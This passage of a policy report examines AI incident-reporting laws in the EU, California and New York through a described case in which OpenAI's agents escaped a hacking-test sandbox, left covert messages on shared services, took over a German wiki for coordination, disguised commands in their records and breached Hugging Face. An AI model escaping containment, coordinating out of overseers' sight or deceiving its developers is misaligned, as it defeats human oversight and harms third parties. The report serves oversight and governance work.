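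Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve harm. The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) that injures or kills someone. The second is a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone. The third is a catastrophe, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind, which doesn't require harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deception in a test designed to produce it doesn't count.

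SB 53 covers incidents involving internal models if they meet this definition, and the reporting form includes a question about whether internal use was involved. Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risks from using models internally.

New York's RAISE Act adopts California's definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's memo on the deal behind the final version, which gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after they determine that one has occurred.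 That is shorter than California's 15 days, but a company could spend a month deciding what happened and still meet the deadline.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who receives the report** | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| **Deadline** | 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours after the developer's determination |
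| **Does an event without serious harm count?** | Generally not | Only some cases of deception | Only some cases of deception |
| **Does an internal model count?** | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| **In force in December 2026?** | Yes | Yes | No, from January 2027 |

### Whether OpenAI had to report its warnings

Nobody was hurt in any of the three warnings before the Hugging Face breach, so only the deception category of California's law could apply to them. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through that category's requirements and conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report even the breach itself.

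They were writing in July, before the public knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. METR later found disguised commands in about 7% of the agents' records, which strengthens the case for deception in July. But in May and June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents sending messages and getting online without permission, which is alarming but not obviously deceptive.

Commentators also disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and their reading fits the wording better. The law excludes only tests designed to produce the deception in question, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. The May messages began during training, so the exception would probably not apply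 to them under either reading.

The hardest requirement to meet is that the event shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. On June 27, the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run. People who thought that would be unlikely to have told the state that the run had made a catastrophe more likely. The duty to report therefore depends on the same judgement that had just failed inside the company. Arnold and Llerena similarly object that reports are supposed to give regulators the information they need to judge the danger, but under these laws a company has to judge the danger before it knows whether to report.

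The EU rules probably didn't cover the May warning either, because the models were still in training and nobody had suffered serious harm. The agents' takeover of the software service in early July comes closer to a serious cybersecurity breach, though it happened on OpenAI's own network.

Suppose the laws had covered all three warnings, New York's law had already been in force, and each deadline had started on the day OpenAI's staff saw the problem. The agents first stole information from Hugging Face on July 11.

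| Warning | Due after 72 hours | Due after 5 days | Due after 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | May 29 | May 31 | June 10 |
| June 27 | June 30 | July 2 | July 12 |
| July 5 | July 8 | July 10 | July 20 |

With a 15-day deadline, only the May warning had to reach a regulator before the breach. With a five-day deadline, all three warnings had to, but the last would have left the regulator one day to act. The incident-reporting section of California's law also gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to stop a test. The office can review the report and pass it to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

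A reporting duty might still have helped by making OpenAI's staff talk to each other. The leaders who restarted the tests in July didn't know about the message board, although two groups of their colleagues did. The EU code requires a report to describe the chain of events that led to an incident, so whoever wrote it would have had to ask those colleagues. Someone could write a California report without asking anybody, because the state requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

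Other developers would have learned very little from these reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and companies may black out what they call trade secrets even in the versions that politicians see, according to CalMatters (2025). Starting in 2027, the public will get a yearly summary that doesn't name the companies.

### The German wiki

Nobody was sure whether a rule applied to another incident from the same spring, in which OpenAI's agents took over DseWiki, a little-used German website for programmers, and turned it into a message board. In late August, two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found more than 15,000 edits by agents while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agent activity, Reuters reported.

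OpenAI's leaders had known about the incident for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after the Reuters story. OpenAI said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face. TNW's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company had treated the takeover as misalignment, meaning that a model behaved in a way its developer didn't intend, but the Hugging Face breach as a security incident. Companies have long-standing procedures for telling victims about security incidents, but OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor other developers had a clear standard for reporting misalignment.

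A spokesperson confirmed on September 7 that OpenAI had sent the European Commission an incident report, but wouldn't tell reporters when it had arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard. It is also unclear which duty the report was meant to satisfy, since nobody has shown that the takeover did measurable harm. OpenAI may have reported more than the law required, perhaps because the Commission had gained the power in August to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

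The researchers' discovery is a good reason to accept reports from outsiders, as California does. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### What incident databases can and can't teach

Volunteers have been collecting AI incidents for years, mostly from news stories. In *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), Richards, Benn and Zilka studied 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database to see who responds after an AI system does harm. Only 48 had a recorded response. Editors began tagging responses in 2023, and since then 5.8% of new incidents have had one.

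A "response" can be as little as a public acknowledgement, so the 5.8% overstates how often companies made a lasting change. But the database would miss any fault that a company fixed without telling journalists. The figure is therefore better evidence of how much companies tell the public than of how much they learn.

Richards and colleagues did not find that companies responded more often when everybody knew they were responsible. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses. The strongest demands for new laws followed incidents with no known culprit, mostly deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video of real people).

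Richards and colleagues also found tentative signs that organisations get better responses than individuals. An organisation might get a formal investigation, for example, while an individual user gets a blog post. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, since the victim was a well-known company that could detect the attack and publicise it. If an agent harms thousands of people slightly, each will have much less power to demand an explanation. The researchers warn that journalists' choices heavily affect the database, so these patterns may not hold for AI incidents in general.

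News stories also rarely explain the technical cause of a failure, so engineers can't learn much from them about preventing similar ones. Incident databases can contain basic mistakes too. The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that dates the takeover to spring 2024, two years too early.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Only about a quarter had relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses, compared with about two thirds for spotting and monitoring AI risks and about 40% for responding to incidents and learning from them.

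The comparison puts incident reporting and near-miss sharing in one category, so the share of countries with a working system for near misses could be well below a quarter. It also assesses what governments have set up, which may differ from what companies do.

### Confidential reports of near misses

In 2023, the researcher Kris Shrishak proposed a confidential near-miss reporting system for AI, like the one in aviation. Aviation's system hides the names of people who report and usually protects them from punishment.

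Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied incident reporting in nine other American industries, including nuclear power, medicines, dams and railways. Their study gives some support to Shrishak's proposal. Most of the incidents available to learn from are near misses. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. A law that covers only major harm would miss nearly all of those incidents.

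Wei and Heim also found that the same reporting system rarely works well for both learning from incidents and punishing those responsible. A company that expects a fine will say as little as possible. Governments therefore tend to require reports of severe harm and run a separate, voluntary system for near misses, often through an agency with no power to punish.

But reporting systems that work for airlines don't always work elsewhere. American railways copied the aviation system and even had NASA run it, yet only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they didn't think it was effective. Wei and Heim suspect that AI developers might be just as reluctant, because they compete fiercely and keep technical details secret. Unions also help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, and AI developers' staff have almost none.

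Anonymity would also be hard to preserve. Thousands of crews fly similar planes, so a report with the names removed could come from almost any of them. But the experts who drafted the EU code's safety rules assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow them. If a report described an unreleased model that escaped from a hacking test, a competitor could probably guess which company had sent it.

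#### Fear of lawsuits

Fear of legal liability is one of the most common reasons people and companies give for not reporting incidents. In one survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report them if lawyers couldn't obtain the reports for use in court. Some firms keep fewer records for the same reason, which makes it harder even for their own staff to learn from a failure.

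OpenAI's experience could make other developers more cautious about what they publish after an incident. In August it published an account, with dates, of three warnings its staff had received before the breach. On November 16, California sued the company, alleging that the breach was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Such an account is useful to anyone trying to prove that a breach was foreseeable, and another company's lawyers might conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

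One solution is to bar courts from using a near-miss report as evidence, while still letting victims of a later accident sue and obtain the underlying logs. Lawmakers could also increase the damages for companies that had kept quiet about an earlier near miss of the same kind. A company would then face less legal risk if it reported the problem and fixed it than if it said nothing.

#### Secrecy

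Some secrecy is justified, because a report that explains how an agent escaped might help another agent, or a criminal, do the same. Companies can usually fix a software weakness within days or weeks and publish the details afterwards, but Wei and Heim note that a fault in a model's behaviour may be much harder to fix.

A regulator could still tell other developers what to check without publishing instructions for an exploit. After the May warning, for example, it could have told them to look for agents leaving messages on any service that several sandboxes share. That wouldn't have revealed the weakness the agents were exploiting, and every developer could have acted on it the same day.

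#### Too many reports

NASA's aviation reporting system had received more than two million reports by 2023, an average of over 40,000 a year, so a well-run office can handle that many. AI agents could produce far more. If a million people used coding agents and an automated reviewer blocked one dangerous command per user each month, a rule that required a report for every blocked command would produce 12 million reports a year.

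Arnold and Llerena propose basing the duty to report on how much a report would change people's understanding of the risk. Developers would describe new kinds of failure in full and could combine familiar events into a periodic count. Officials could drop a category once they understood it well. In urgent cases, a company could send a short notice at once and the details after containing the problem, so that paperwork wouldn't delay the response.

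This requires somebody to decide what counts as new, and a vague rule is easy to evade. Wei and Heim give the example of some American states that exempted encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies didn't report breaches in which thieves had stolen the encryption key too. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%, which suggests that a well-written duty to report can also make companies more careful.

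### Independent investigations

A company's honest incident report may still miss the cause. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of serious AI incidents. Its own investigation at OpenAI shows why they are needed, because the scope it agreed with the company excluded the earlier incidents and why the tests had continued.

The usual model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated Uber's fatal crash and the collision near Washington. According to Wei and Heim, companies are more willing to cooperate with it because it can't regulate or fine anyone, and because they have a chance to take part in an investigation and see what it finds.

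Arnold and Llerena, of the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), list questions that such an investigator could ask about the breach, including how OpenAI detected it and whether similar incidents should have alerted the company beforehand. OpenAI has answered many of these voluntarily. But they point out that under a voluntary system, the most open companies face the most criticism, while companies that stay silent avoid it. In LawAI's summary of a later event, Arnold calls for mandatory reporting backed by the power to investigate.

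The main difficulty in investigating AI incidents is access. Investigators would need a company's logs, its unreleased models and the right to interview staff without a manager present. Companies will object that this puts their most valuable secrets at risk. But OpenAI let three outsiders read agents' records in its offices while its own investigation was under way, so companies' reluctance is probably a bigger obstacle than practicality. A law would mainly give investigators the right to ask questions that the company would rather leave out.

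### Public action since July

Few of the public responses to the breach bind anyone yet. "Pacing the Frontier", the letter that AI company employees signed in July, demands slower development but doesn't oblige any company to comply.

Days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face hack, a bipartisan group of six House members proposed a bill requiring security audits of the most powerful AI models. Developers would have to submit their models to auditors accredited by the Commerce Department, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The office also describes a second proposal, the Kill Switch Act, which would let federal authorities halt AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face* reports that a third proposal, a draft called the Great American AI Act, would require developers of leading models to disclose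 risks.

These proposals would address near misses in different ways. An audit might find a weak sandbox before any agent escaped from it. A disclosure rule could warn other companies, depending on what it covered. A power to halt models would have been useful in June only if somebody in government had known that a model needed halting.

In August 2026 the White House announced a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI systems, but the review process is classified, according to *Coleman's AI Policy Update (August 3–7, 2026)* (Coleman, 2026). Classification may be sensible for details about hacking, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the reviews have changed anything.

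| Action | What kind of action it is | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Demand | Binds nobody |
| House bill on security audits | Proposal | Lapses in January unless Congress passes it first |
| Kill Switch Act | Proposal | Lapses in January unless Congress passes it first |
| Great American AI Act | Proposal, published as a draft | Lapses in January unless Congress passes it first |
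| White House review framework | Voluntary programme | Announced in August; process classified |
| OpenAI's framework for reporting misalignment | Company's promise | Promised in September |
| California's lawsuit against OpenAI | Legal claim | Binds OpenAI only if the state wins or the company settles |
| EU power to fine developers of general-purpose models | Binding | In force since August 2 |
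| New York's RAISE Act | Binding once in force | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The two binding changes in the table were under way before the July breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave the start date for EU enforcement a year in advance, and Hochul signed the final RAISE Act in March. These changes are evidence that governments can act before a disaster, but not that they learned from the breach. The new rules also don't cover most near misses.

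Five months is a short time for a legislature to act. The SEC approved its first new trading rule five weeks after the flash crash, but it already had the legal power to do so, which lawmakers still have to create for AI. New York's new office will be able to write its own rules, so it may be able to clarify what companies have to report without waiting for another law.

California's lawsuit could bring change sooner than a bill. A settlement might legally require OpenAI to keep its new safeguards for years, whereas they are now a company policy that managers can withdraw. But it would bind only OpenAI, and because the case is about one breach, the settlement may do little to address other kinds of failure.

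California's first yearly summary of reported incidents is due in 2027. If it lists no incidents for the year OpenAI's agents broke into another company, lawmakers will have a simple argument for widening the definition of an incident.
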